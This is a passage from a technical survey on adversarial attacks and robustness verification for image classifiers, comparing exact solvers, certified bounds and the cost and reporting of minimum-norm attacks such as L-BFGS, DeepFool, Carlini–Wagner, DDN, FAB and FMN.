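Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with a new loss proposed as a defence. With perturbations of up to 8/255, standard PGD reduced its accuracy to 90.2%. After they divided the classifier's scores by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%, and a larger step size lowered it to 2.5%. FAB reduced accuracy to 0.3% without rescaling, because it uses only the direction of the gradients of score differences, not their length.

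The L-BFGS search should be less exposed to this problem, because it minimises the loss for a chosen wrong label l, and that loss is steep when the model gives l almost no probability. This helps only if the code computes the loss directly from the scores, since code that first rounds the probability of l to zero also has no usable gradient. No gradient-based search can work through a layer that rounds its input, because that layer's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

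It is hard to tell from a good score whether masking is present. The usual test is to design a stronger attack for that model, which is slow and can fail. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues for treating masking as a matter of degree and looks for metrics that would detect it without a custom attack.

### Computing the exact minimum

In principle, a solver can find the smallest perturbation for a ReLU network exactly. Each on/off pattern of the hidden units gives a linear program, and the smallest solution over all patterns is the true minimum. But a network with 72 hidden units has 2⁷² (about 4.7 × 10²¹) patterns, so the solver has to rule out nearly all of them without examining them individually.

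Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, do this by giving the solver a yes/no variable for each ReLU. Let s be the unit's input, y its output, and l and u the lowest and highest values that s can take, with l below 0 and u above 0. The variable a is 0 or 1, and the constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ s, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ s − l·(1 − a).

The first and third constraints force y to be 0 when a = 0, and the second and fourth force y to equal s when a = 1. These are the two states of a ReLU, and the rest of the network is already linear. The solver then minimises ε while requiring that no pixel change by more than ε and that a wrong class receive the highest score.

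Solvers for such problems usually begin by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. This gives an ordinary linear program, whose minimum can't be larger than the true one. They then fix the variables one at a time at 0 or 1, and drop any branch that can't contain a smaller perturbation than one already found. In the one-unit model, the branch with a = 0 gives a distance of 2 and the branch with a = 1 gives 1, which proves that the minimum is 1.

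Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, measured how far the Carlini–Wagner attack is from the true minimum. They used Reluplex, a solver that either finds a perturbation within a given distance or proves that none exists. Starting with the interval between 0 and the distance that the attack had found, they kept halving it until it was less than 0.001 wide. The network had three layers of 24 hidden units and classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. Ten images with nine wrong labels each gave 90 searches per setting, and they repeated the experiment on an adversarially trained copy. These are the results for the searches that finished:

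| Network and norm | Searches finished | Mean distance, attack | Mean distance, exact | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

(Carlini and colleagues disregard the second row because so few of its searches finished.)

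On average the attack came close to the smallest perturbation, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than what it found. For an image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the exact perturbations were between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's, depending on the target label. In the worst cases, gradient descent had started by moving away from the nearest adversarial example, as in the one-unit model. The attack found the true minimum when it started with a small step towards it, but random steps did not help much.

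The averages may also make the attack look better than it is. On the ordinary network under L-infinity, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 for the searches that finished and 0.063 for all 90, so it must have been about 0.078 for the 52 that ran out of time, for which the exact minimum is unknown.

Exact distances can also show whether a defence works. In the 35 L-infinity searches that finished for both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165. No future attack can change this result for those images and targets. In seven of the 35 cases, though, the minimum distance fell, by an average of 12.8%.

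### How large a network can an exact method handle?

Tjeng and colleagues computed exact minimum distances two to three orders of magnitude faster than Reluplex, but still on very small MNIST networks, with two or three hidden layers of 20 units each. They could handle much larger networks when the question was only whether any perturbation within a fixed budget works. For one convolutional design with 4,804 ReLUs, trained separately for each budget, they found the exact robust accuracy and compared it with the result of PGD:

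| L-infinity budget | Robust accuracy by PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% |

PGD was most likely to fail on images whose smallest adversarial perturbation was just within the budget ε. Tjeng and colleagues point out that someone could exploit this by training a network so that the smallest perturbation is just below ε for as many images as possible. The network would then appear robust when tested with PGD, even though adversarial perturbations within the budget existed for those images.

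The largest network tested was a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, and the solver timed out on only 0.31% of the images. But this network misclassified 72.93% of the test images even without a perturbation. Its designers had trained it to be easy to certify, and for a typical image only about 1,900 of its units were uncertain, meaning that they could change state within the perturbation budget. Only these units needed a yes/no variable. The number of uncertain units affects the running time much more than the total number of units does. Two MNIST networks had the same 4,804-unit design, but one took 3.5 seconds per image and the other 136, because the first had about 121 uncertain units and the second 546.

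### Lower bounds that scale further

Proving that no perturbation below a certain size works is easier than finding the exact minimum. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines and uses the lines to bound each layer in turn, up to the class scores. A binary search then finds the largest ε at which the original class is guaranteed to score higher than the target. Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex and worked on networks with over 10,000 neurons.

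The speed comes at the cost of looser bounds. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the paper gives these average L-infinity distances for 100 images with random target labels:

| Method | Type of result | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-Lin | proven lower bound | 0.031 |
| CLEVER | estimated lower bound | 0.043 |
| Reluplex | exact minimum | 0.078 |
| Carlini–Wagner | upper bound | 0.081 |

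Here the attack's estimate is only 4% above the true minimum, while the proven lower bound is 60% below it. On a network this small, the attack estimates the distance much more accurately, but only the bound provides a guarantee. Tjeng and colleagues also found that the best certified L-infinity bound was less than half the true minimum.

CLEVER, the second method in the table, is an attempt to get a lower bound for networks of any size. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, start from the argument that gave 0.4 in the one-unit model. Let g be the lead of the current class over another class. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance (L is called its Lipschitz constant), no perturbation shorter than g/L can remove the lead. Because L is very hard to compute for a deep network, CLEVER estimates it from samples:

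1. Draw 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image, and compute the size of the gradient of g at each point.
2. Keep the largest value from each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, a standard model for maxima that have an upper limit, to the 500 values. Its upper limit is the estimate of L.
4. Divide g at the original image by this estimate, and cap the result at 5.

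This takes 512,000 gradients per image and target label. If the samples miss the steepest places, the estimate of L is too low and the score is too high. A true lower bound can never exceed the size of a perturbation that works, but in the paper's own results the score sometimes did. With the least likely class as the target, 25% of images on Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, had an L2 score larger than the perturbation that the Carlini–Wagner attack found. Weng and colleagues note that the differences were fairly small. On an MNIST network with capped ReLUs, however, the average score for such targets was 3.31, while the attack's average distance was 2.35.

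Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network:

h(x) = ceil(255·x)/255.

A staircase function rounds each pixel up to one of the 255 steps between 0 and 1, which hardly affects the network's answers. But the function is flat almost everywhere, so every gradient that CLEVER samples is zero and the score is as high as possible. In the one-unit model, a fine enough staircase would give a score of 5, although a change of about 1 flips the answer.

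CLEVER's theory doesn't cover functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very steep ramps. The ramps meet the theory's assumptions, and if they are narrow enough, random samples almost never land on one. He also argued that on a real computer, rounding gives every function that isn't constant jumps. Saturated units, whose gradient rounds to zero, can therefore cause the same failure by accident, and CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

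*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replied that CLEVER uses the class scores before softmax, which avoids saturation at softmax, and that with so many random samples, some are likely to fall outside a small masked region. It accepted that layers like the staircase need separate treatment. The reply addresses some accidental masking, but CLEVER still gives an estimate rather than a bound. The network with capped ReLUs may be an example of what Goodfellow described, since a ReLU has zero gradient once it reaches its cap.

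### Exact verifiers in 2025 and 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports on an annual competition between verification tools, in which eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The tools ran on hardware of equal cost, and the teams had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. The tools try to prove or refute given properties of a network, such as whether its answer stays the same within a fixed budget. To find a minimum distance, one has to run such a tool repeatedly with different budgets, as Carlini and colleagues did with Reluplex.

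The report on the following year's competition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), cites new work on detecting unsound verifiers, which can certify false properties. The reliability of a certificate therefore depends on the verifier's code, but a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that exact verification is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, so verifiers still either compute approximate bounds or use much more computation. For most large networks, a minimum-norm score is still only an upper bound on the smallest perturbation, and the gap between the two is unknown. The practical way to tighten this bound is to run several different attacks and keep the smallest perturbation found for each input.

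## What does the search cost, and how did later methods cut the cost?

Running several attacks on every image is practical only if each attack takes little compute. The L-BFGS search takes a lot because it repeats a long optimisation for every wrong label and every value of c.

### Counting the passes

Suppose the outer search tries 10 values of c, each L-BFGS run takes 50 steps, and each step needs one forward and one backward pass. A digit has nine wrong labels, so the search takes

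10 × 50 × 9 × 2 = 9,000 passes per image,

or 90 million for the 10,000 test images in MNIST. The fast gradient sign method needs two passes per image, or 20,000 in total, which is 4,500 times fewer.

These settings are modest. Tabacof and Valle allowed up to 150 iterations per run, and some L-BFGS steps need extra passes because the first step length is unsuitable. The number of classes matters even more. With 999 wrong labels, as on ImageNet, the modest settings above require 999,000 passes for one photograph. Carlini and Wagner had the same problem with their attack, and tried only 100 randomly chosen target labels per ImageNet image.

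### Why L-BFGS suits batches badly

The number of passes only partly determines how long the search takes. A graphics processor (GPU) applies the same operation to many images at once, so it processes a hundred images in one batch much faster than one at a time. Batching works well as long as every image needs the same operation at the same moment.

A line search breaks that pattern because it tries a different number of step lengths for different images. If each image has a 10% chance of needing a second try, the chance that none of 100 images needs one is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Almost every step therefore requires an extra pass for a few images, and the program must either hold the others until that pass finishes or regroup the batch.

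The curvature estimate takes up memory because each image needs its own stored pairs. The OverFeat example needs 4.4 million numbers per image, so a batch of 128 images needs about 563 million, or 2.3 gigabytes at four bytes each. Treating the batch as one large optimisation problem would make all the images share one step length and one curvature estimate, even though their borders have different shapes.

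### DeepFool: stepping to an estimated border

*DeepFool* does without c, the line search and the separate run for each label. It pretends that the classifier is linear near the current point, calculates where the border would then be, and goes there. For a two-class model with score g, the step is

r = −g(x) · ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖₂².

In the two-input model, g is 2 and its gradient is (3, 4), so the step is −2/25 × (3, 4) = (−0.24, −0.32). The method has found the shortest L2 perturbation with one gradient. A neural network is not linear, so the first step usually lands near the border but not on it. The method then recalculates the border from the new point and steps again, repeating this until the network's answer changes.

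With more than two classes, each step compares the current class with every other class k:

1. Compute the gap between the two scores, and the gradient of that gap.
2. Divide the gap by the length of the gradient to estimate the distance to the border with class k.
3. Step to the border with the smallest estimated distance.

The steps can converge on the border without crossing it, so the method lengthens the final perturbation by 2%.

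In the experiments, the search took fewer than three steps on average. With ten classes, a step needs one forward pass and about ten backward passes, one for each score, so three steps take about 33 passes instead of 9,000. The paper measured these times per image on a 2015 laptop without GPU acceleration. The sizes are average L2 lengths relative to the length of the image:

| Network | Time, DeepFool | Time, L-BFGS | Time, sign method | Size, DeepFool | Size, L-BFGS | Size, sign method |
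|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.11 s | over 4 s | 0.02 s | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.05 s | over 2 s | 0.01 s | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 1.1 s | over 50 s | 0.18 s | 0.023 | 0.024 | 0.12 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 s | over 7 s | 0.05 s | 0.030 | 0.039 | 0.13 |

DeepFool was at least 32 to 45 times faster than L-BFGS. At these speeds, 10,000 images on the largest CIFAR-10 network would take about three hours with DeepFool and nearly six days with L-BFGS. On ImageNet, DeepFool took 0.5 to 0.8 seconds per image on a small GPU, but the paper gives no L-BFGS figures.

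DeepFool's perturbations were also slightly shorter than those from L-BFGS. This is surprising for a method that stops at the first misclassification, and suggests that the L-BFGS runs had not converged or had used a coarse search over c. DeepFool has its own accuracy problem, because each step goes from the current point to the nearest estimated border and nothing pulls the path back towards the original image. This fits its poor results on the adversarially trained MNIST networks in the previous section.

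### Carlini–Wagner: a better loss but the same outer search

Carlini and Wagner kept the structure of the L-BFGS search and replaced its parts. They minimise

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max(Z_other − Z_target, 0),

where Z_target is the target label's score before softmax and Z_other is the highest score among the other labels. Here c multiplies the loss, not the distance.

The new loss is zero once the target label has the highest score, so it doesn't cause the overshoot that cross-entropy does. In the two-input model, the new objective at distance t along the shortest path is

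t² + c · max(2 − 5t, 0).

Its minimum is at the true distance, t = 0.40, for every c of 0.16 or more. With cross-entropy, only one value of c put the minimum at that distance.

An optimiser that always found the lowest point could therefore use any large c. Gradient descent doesn't always find it, because with a large c its first steps reduce the loss as fast as possible, regardless of the distance. Carlini and Wagner found that on MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and that with c above 1 it always succeeded but produced longer perturbations. The smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of the best in 70% of cases and within 30% in 98%, so they kept a binary search over c for each image.

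They also compared seven losses. With randomly chosen target labels on MNIST, the average distance was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the score gap. The score gap also helped L-BFGS on networks trained with defensive distillation, a proposed defence that makes the scores very large. With cross-entropy, L-BFGS stopped immediately on these networks because the gradient rounded to zero, but with the score gap it no longer failed.

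To keep pixels in range, the attack optimises a new variable w and sets each pixel to

x′ᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ᵢ always lies between 0 and 1, so the optimiser doesn't have to enforce these limits. Carlini and Wagner used Adam, which sets a step size for each value from running averages of its gradient and squared gradient. Adam has no line search, and it stores only two numbers per pixel value, or about 0.15 gigabytes for the batch of 128 OverFeat images. It needed far fewer steps than plain gradient descent to find perturbations of the same quality.

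These changes made the attack suitable for GPUs, where running hundreds of attacks at once made it 10 to 100 times faster. But the number of passes went up. In the comparison of losses, the search tried 20 values of c with 10,000 Adam steps each, or 400,000 passes per target label and 3.6 million for all nine. This was deliberately thorough, since 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the final result. Carlini and Wagner still describe their L2 and L-infinity attacks as typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. They gave no exact times because some of the programs they compared ran in parallel and others did not.

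### DDN: adjusting the length directly

In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) plotted the best constants that the Carlini–Wagner search found for MNIST images. The constants ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000, and were often higher for adversarially trained models. So no single constant would work well for all images, and a search that covers such a range wastes most of its runs.

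Their attack, DDN (decoupled direction and norm), has no penalty and therefore no constant to find. It keeps a current length ε and repeats these steps:

1. Take a step of fixed length along the gradient, in the direction that makes the correct answer less likely.
2. If the current image already gets a wrong answer, multiply ε by 1 − γ. Otherwise, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the whole perturbation to length ε, and clip the pixels to the legal range.

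The gradient sets only the direction, and a yes-or-no check sets the length. At the end, the attack returns the shortest perturbation that worked.

The two-input model shows how this replaces the outer search. ε starts at 1 and γ is 0.05. The model classifies the original image correctly, so ε rises to 1.05, which is more than enough to change the answer. ε then shrinks by 5% per step, and after 19 steps in total the attack has a successful perturbation of length 0.417. The next length, 0.396, is too short, so ε rises again. It then moves back and forth across the boundary, and each pair of steps multiplies it by 1 − γ², a reduction of 0.25%. After 41 steps it reaches 0.406, the same result that the L-BFGS search obtained with nine complete optimisation runs.

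Rony and colleagues report that their attack, DDN, finds adversarial examples at distances comparable to those of the Carlini–Wagner attack with about a hundredth of the iterations. Attacking 1,000 ImageNet photographs without a set target label took DDN less than 10 minutes and Carlini–Wagner more than 35 hours. DDN was fast enough to use during training, where every update of the model needs new adversarial examples. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 67.6% accuracy under L2 perturbations of up to 0.5, compared with 56.1% for the leading defence at the time.

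### FAB: following the border back

FAB (fast adaptive boundary attack) goes back to DeepFool's estimated border and corrects the tendency to drift away from the original image. At each step, Croce and Hein compute two projections onto the estimated border, one from the current point and one from the original image. Both respect the pixel limits. The next point is a weighted mix of the two, with weight

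α = min(d / (d + d₀), α_max)

on the projection from the original image. Here d is the current point's distance to the estimated border and d₀ is the original image's. When the current point is already close to the border, α is small and the attack stays near it, because the estimate is reliable only nearby. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they capped α at 0.1.

Whenever the answer changes, FAB moves 10% of the way back to the original image and continues from there, whereas DeepFool would stop. This lets FAB follow the border towards closer points. Each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, so 100 iterations take 300 passes, and a final refinement adds three forward passes.

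This count understates the computation in FAB's backward pass, which needs the gradient of every class score to find the nearest border. Time and memory therefore grow with the number of classes. For ImageNet, Croce and Hein propose a version that considers only the border with one chosen class at a time. The time and memory it needs per step do not depend on the number of classes, and any wrong answer still counts as a success.

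They measured these times for 1,000 images, including all random restarts:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 944 s | 3,691 s |
| FAB, 10 restarts | 161 s | 1,209 s |
| FAB, 100 restarts | 1,613 s | 12,093 s |
| PGD, 100 restarts, five budgets | 3,825 s | 31,900 s |

(The PGD times are for L-infinity and L2. L1 took longer.)

FAB with 10 restarts was about six times faster than Carlini–Wagner on MNIST and three times faster on CIFAR-10, but with 100 restarts it was slower on both. PGD had to run again for each of the five budgets, although skipping images already misclassified at a smaller budget would have saved some time.

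### FMN: the update rule in full

DDN works only for L2, because it always rescales the perturbation to a length of exactly ε, which hinders the search under other norms. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the idea to L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. Its attack, FMN (fast minimum-norm), requires only that the perturbation be no larger than ε.

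Let L(x) be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. It is negative when the model is wrong. Write δ for the current perturbation, δ* for the smallest successful one so far, and p for the chosen norm. The attack starts with δ = 0. At step k of K it first updates the limit:

- If the model is still right and the attack has not yet succeeded, ε_k = ‖δ_{k−1}‖_p + L / ‖∇L‖_q.
- If the model is right but the attack has succeeded before, ε_k = ε_{k−1} · (1 + γ_k).
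- If the model is wrong, save δ_{k−1} as δ* if it is the smallest so far, and set ε_k = min(ε_{k−1} · (1 − γ_k), ‖δ*‖_p).

It then updates the perturbation:

δ_k = clip( Π_ε( δ_{k−1} − α_k · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂ ) ).

Π_ε brings the perturbation back within the limit if it is too large. For L-infinity this means capping each change at ε, for L2 shrinking the whole perturbation, and for L0 keeping only the ε largest changes. (L1 needs a short algorithm of its own.) "Clip" keeps the pixels between 0 and 1. Both step sizes shrink along a cosine curve, from γ₀ to γ_K in the case of γ:

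γ_k = γ_K + ½ (γ₀ − γ_K)(1 + cos(πk/K)),

and α_k follows the same formula. The shrinking steps reduce the back-and-forth across the border, so the last part of the search makes finer adjustments than DDN does.

The first rule for ε is DeepFool's distance estimate. The norm q is the dual of p: L2 when p is L2, L1 when p is L-infinity, and L-infinity when p is L1. In the two-input model, this estimate gives the exact distances from the first section (0.4, 0.286 and 0.5) with one gradient computation.

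Like the other attacks, FMN can start in the wrong direction. In the one-unit model from the previous section, it would move right and settle near 2, although the nearest border is at −1. For such cases, Pintor and colleagues suggest starting from an input that the model already assigns to another class and using a 10-step binary search to find the border between that input and the original. Starting from −1.5, the search would lead almost exactly to −1. This helps only if the starting input happens to lie on the same side of the original as the nearest border.

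### How many queries did each attack need?

Pintor and colleagues ran five attacks on 1,000 test images from each dataset and counted the queries each attack needed to come within 10% of its own result after 1,000 queries. They counted only forward passes as queries, so an attack that also does one backward pass per step uses about twice as many passes as the table shows. The Brendel–Bethge attack (BB) starts from a misclassified image and moves along the border towards the original.

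The MNIST networks were M1 (ordinary training), M2 (adversarial training for L-infinity), M3 (training on DDN examples) and M4 (training with interval bounds, which make a network easier to certify). The CIFAR-10 networks were C1 (adversarial training for L-infinity), C2 (the same with extra unlabelled images) and C3 (training on DDN examples). The counts for attacks without a set target label were:

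| Norm | Attack | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | BB | 22 | 43 | 68 | 114 | 497 | 372 | 58 |
| L0 | FMN | 22 | 82 | 38 | 182 | 48 | 71 | 37 |
| L1 | FAB | 44 | 242 | 152 | 569 | 124 | 220 | 72 |
| L1 | BB | 24 | 314 | 83 | 391 | 674 | 570 | 34 |
| L1 | FMN | 21 | 363 | 34 | 631 | 48 | 85 | 31 |
| L2 | FAB | 14 | 60 | 40 | 532 | 18 | 28 | 14 |
| L2 | Carlini–Wagner | 110 | 799 | 335 | – | 67 | 39 | 33 |
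| L2 | BB | 20 | 24 | 20 | 337 | 22 | 23 | 22 |
| L2 | DDN | 12 | 136 | 15 | 474 | 13 | 20 | 4 |
| L2 | FMN | 16 | 94 | 16 | 190 | 28 | 23 | 7 |
| L-infinity | FAB | 36 | 50 | 44 | 11 | 50 | 50 | 54 |
| L-infinity | BB | 19 | 17 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| L-infinity | FMN | 9 | 10 | 22 | 5 | 22 | 15 | 14 |

Under L2, the Carlini–Wagner attack is the slowest on every network for which it has a result, as expected, since it is the only attack here that searches over c. FMN needed more than 100 queries in only four of its 28 cases, all of them on M2 or M4. Pintor and colleagues suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the images slow the attack on such networks. The computation a search needs therefore depends on the model as well as the method, and a number of queries that is ample for an ordinary network may be too small for a robust one.

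Each count measures how quickly an attack reaches its own final result, so a low count doesn't always mean a good attack. On M2, DDN settled after 136 queries, but at a median L2 distance of 1.71, while FMN reached 1.23. The counts also exclude tuning. For the main comparison of distances, Pintor and colleagues ran each attack 10 to 16 times per image with different settings or starting points and kept the best result. When they used one setting for all images, FMN's median L0 distance on M2 rose from 9 changed values to 33, and BB's from 8 to 152.

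The time per query also differs between methods. On C1 under L2, a query took 84 milliseconds with FAB, 26 with Carlini–Wagner, 25 with FMN and 24 with DDN. FAB takes longer because it computes gradients for all ten classes. Multiplying these times by the query counts gives about 1.7 seconds for Carlini–Wagner, 1.5 for FAB, 0.7 for FMN and 0.3 for DDN. FAB's low query count therefore saves almost no time on this network, and DDN is faster than its successor, FMN. FMN's speed advantage is clearest under L1 and L0 on the CIFAR-10 networks.

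### Tuning FMN automatically

An attack without c still has settings, such as its step size. *HO-FMN* (Mura, Floris and colleagues, 2024) lets FMN's loss, optimiser and step-size schedule each be swapped for alternatives, which gives 12 combinations. For each combination, a program tries 32 groups of settings on a batch of images. The first eight are spread across the possible range. The program then fits a statistical model to predict the median distance each group of settings will give, and uses it to choose the other 24.

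One FMN run of 200 steps on 128 images took 7.5 seconds, and tuning one combination took 263 seconds, or 35 times as long. Tuning all 12 combinations would take about 53 minutes, while one run on 10,000 images would take about 10 minutes. But tuning is needed only once per model, whereas the search over c is needed for every image.

Mura and colleagues tested the result on 12 robust networks under L-infinity, with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The best tuned versions reduced robust accuracy by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points more than standard FMN. In six of the nine CIFAR-10 cases, the best combination kept the original attack's plain gradient descent and cosine schedule but divided the score gap by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so one step size can suit more models.

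They also compared tuned FMN with a binary search over ε that used APGD as its fixed-budget attack. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On 128 CIFAR-10 images, tuned FMN took about 5 seconds, not counting the tuning, and found a median distance of 0.053. Five rounds of APGD took 18 to 20 seconds and reached 0.054. The binary search started with an interval of 32/255, so five halvings could locate each distance only to within 1/255.

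### σ-zero: few changed pixels

L0 is the hardest norm for a gradient-based search, because the number of changed pixels moves in whole steps and has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner instead ran their L2 attack repeatedly, freezing the pixel that contributed least after each run, until the attack no longer succeeded. This took many optimisation runs, although each could start from the previous solution.

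Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

The attack approximates the number of changed pixel values with a sum in which a change of 0.3 counts as 0.99, a change of 0.03 as 0.47, and no change as 0. It minimises this sum, divided by the number of input values, plus a loss that is zero when the model is wrong and at least 1 when it is right. While the model is right, the loss is the larger term, so the attack mainly tries to make the model wrong. Once the model is wrong, only the sum is left to reduce. The attack therefore doesn't need to search for a weight to balance the two terms.

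The approximation tends to leave many tiny changes, each of which adds 1 to the true L0 size. After every step, σ-zero therefore sets all changes smaller than a threshold τ to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises while the model is wrong and falls while it is right. FMN adjusts ε in a similar way, but in the opposite direction.

A run of 1,000 steps takes 2,000 passes. Cinà and colleagues used the same settings for all 18 models they tested, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They report that σ-zero succeeded more often, changed fewer values and ran faster than the competing sparse attacks.

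### Where the savings went

In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) turned APGD into a minimum-norm attack, APGD_min. It sets its first limit from a distance estimate, then shrinks the limit after a success and expands it otherwise, as FMN does, so one run replaces the binary search over ε. They ran it alongside FMN, DDN, σ-zero and other minimum-norm attacks, for at most 500 steps per run. They count each forward pass and each backward pass as a query, so a run uses at most 1,000 queries, a ninth of the number in the L-BFGS example.

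Besides one initial run per image, each attack ran against the nine most probable wrong labels, and attacks that allow random starts also ran from five random starts. An attack with all 15 runs uses up to 15,000 queries per image, more than the 9,000 in the L-BFGS example. Some of these runs turned out to be unnecessary. When Scionis and colleagues selected combinations of attacks for a limited budget, they gave FMN only 100 queries per run under L1.

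## Why do two groups get different numbers for the same model?

Two groups can run "the L-BFGS attack" on the same network and publish different distances without either of them making a mistake, because the name specifies the optimiser and little else. To repeat a published score, a second group also needs to know:

- the norm that the search minimises, and the unit in which the paper reports it
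- the loss, and whether the constant multiplies the loss or the norm
- the range of constants, and the rule for moving from one to the next
- the number of optimisation steps, and the rule for stopping early
- the starting point
- whether the attack aims at one particular wrong label, and how it picks that label
- what counts as success (a wrong top answer, say, or a correct label that is no longer among the top five)
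- what happens to images on which the search fails
- whether the image must still fool the model after rounding to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file
- whether the score is a mean or a median, and over which images.

Papers often leave several of these open. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, covered the whole outer search in one sentence.

### How much the choices matter

Even a perfect search gives different numbers under different measures of size. In the two-input model from the first section, the smallest L2 perturbation of the input (0.8, 0.7) has length 0.40. Its root-mean-square change is 0.283, its squared length is 0.16 and its mean squared change is 0.08. A search under L1 finds a different perturbation, with size 0.5, or an average of 0.25 per input value.

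Readers can convert a single image's distance to its square and back, but they need the individual distances to convert a mean. Choosing between mean distance and mean squared distance can also reverse a ranking. Suppose one model has distances of 1 and 5 on two images, and another has 3.2 on both. The second model is more robust by mean distance (3.2 against 3), but the first is more robust by mean squared distance (13 against 10.24). Means and medians can disagree in the same way. Distances of 1, 1 and 7 have a higher mean than 2, 2 and 2, but a lower median.

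Groups can also get different numbers because they handle failed searches differently. If the search finds a distance of 1 for each of nine images and nothing for the tenth, the mean is 1 if a group drops the failure and 1.9 if it counts the failure as 10. The median is 1 either way, which is a good reason to prefer it when failures are rare.

The search over the constant can matter more than any of this. Suppose the constant multiplies the loss, starts at 0.01 and rises tenfold after each failure. After the first success, the search tries the midpoint between the highest constant that failed and the lowest that succeeded. On the two-input model, this gives:

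| Runs of L-BFGS | Smallest distance found |
|---|---|
| 2 | none |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.40 |

With three runs, the model looks about 50% more robust than with five. CleverHans' *attacks module*, the documentation of an open-source attack library, lists a starting constant of 0.01 and five search steps as the defaults for its L-BFGS attack. Five steps are enough here, but a model whose best constant is far from 0.01 would need more.

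Rounding matters because a smallest perturbation moves the image only just across the border. In the two-input model, the perturbed input is (0.56, 0.38). Rounding to the nearest brightness levels, 143 and 97 out of 255, makes g 0.004, so the model classifies the input correctly again. A group that tests saved image files therefore has to lengthen the perturbation slightly or record a failure. The effect is probably larger on photographs, where the perturbation changes each value very little. Szegedy and colleagues measured an average change of about 1.7 levels on AlexNet, and rounding can move any value by up to half a level.

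That AlexNet average also came from only 64 images. If distances vary between images with a standard deviation of half the mean, an average over 64 images has a standard error of about 6%. Two groups that drew different images could easily get averages 10% apart by chance.

### What "the L-BFGS attack" has meant

Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, attacked three ImageNet classifiers with L-BFGS and cited the 2013 paper for the method. But their version minimises

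η·‖r‖₁ + loss, with η fixed at 10⁻⁶.

Luo and colleagues used a loss with no target label. It equals the score of the correct class until the model counts as wrong, and zero after that. The model counts as wrong only when the correct class is no longer among its top five answers, which can take a longer perturbation than changing the top answer. Luo and colleagues also kept the direction of the perturbation that L-BFGS returned and searched for the shortest length that still made the model wrong, instead of searching over η.

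With this constant, L-BFGS failed on about 0.5% of the images, all of which had a classification score above 0.9. For those images, they stopped L-BFGS after one iteration and rescaled the result to fool the model. L-BFGS has no stored gradients at that point, so its first step follows the gradient. A few of the distances therefore come from a much cruder attack than the rest. Even so, the classifiers got between 0.48% and 1.04% of the perturbed images right, because fooling the model on some images required a length outside the range of the search.

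The effect of the constant 10⁻⁶ depends on the scale of the pixels. The reported perturbation sizes only make sense on a scale from 0 to 255. AlexNet took 227 × 227 colour images, or 154,587 values, so an average change of 5 levels per value adds up to about 773,000 and gives a penalty of 0.77. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, the same perturbation has a penalty of only 0.003. A group that used the same constant on that scale would barely penalize large perturbations.

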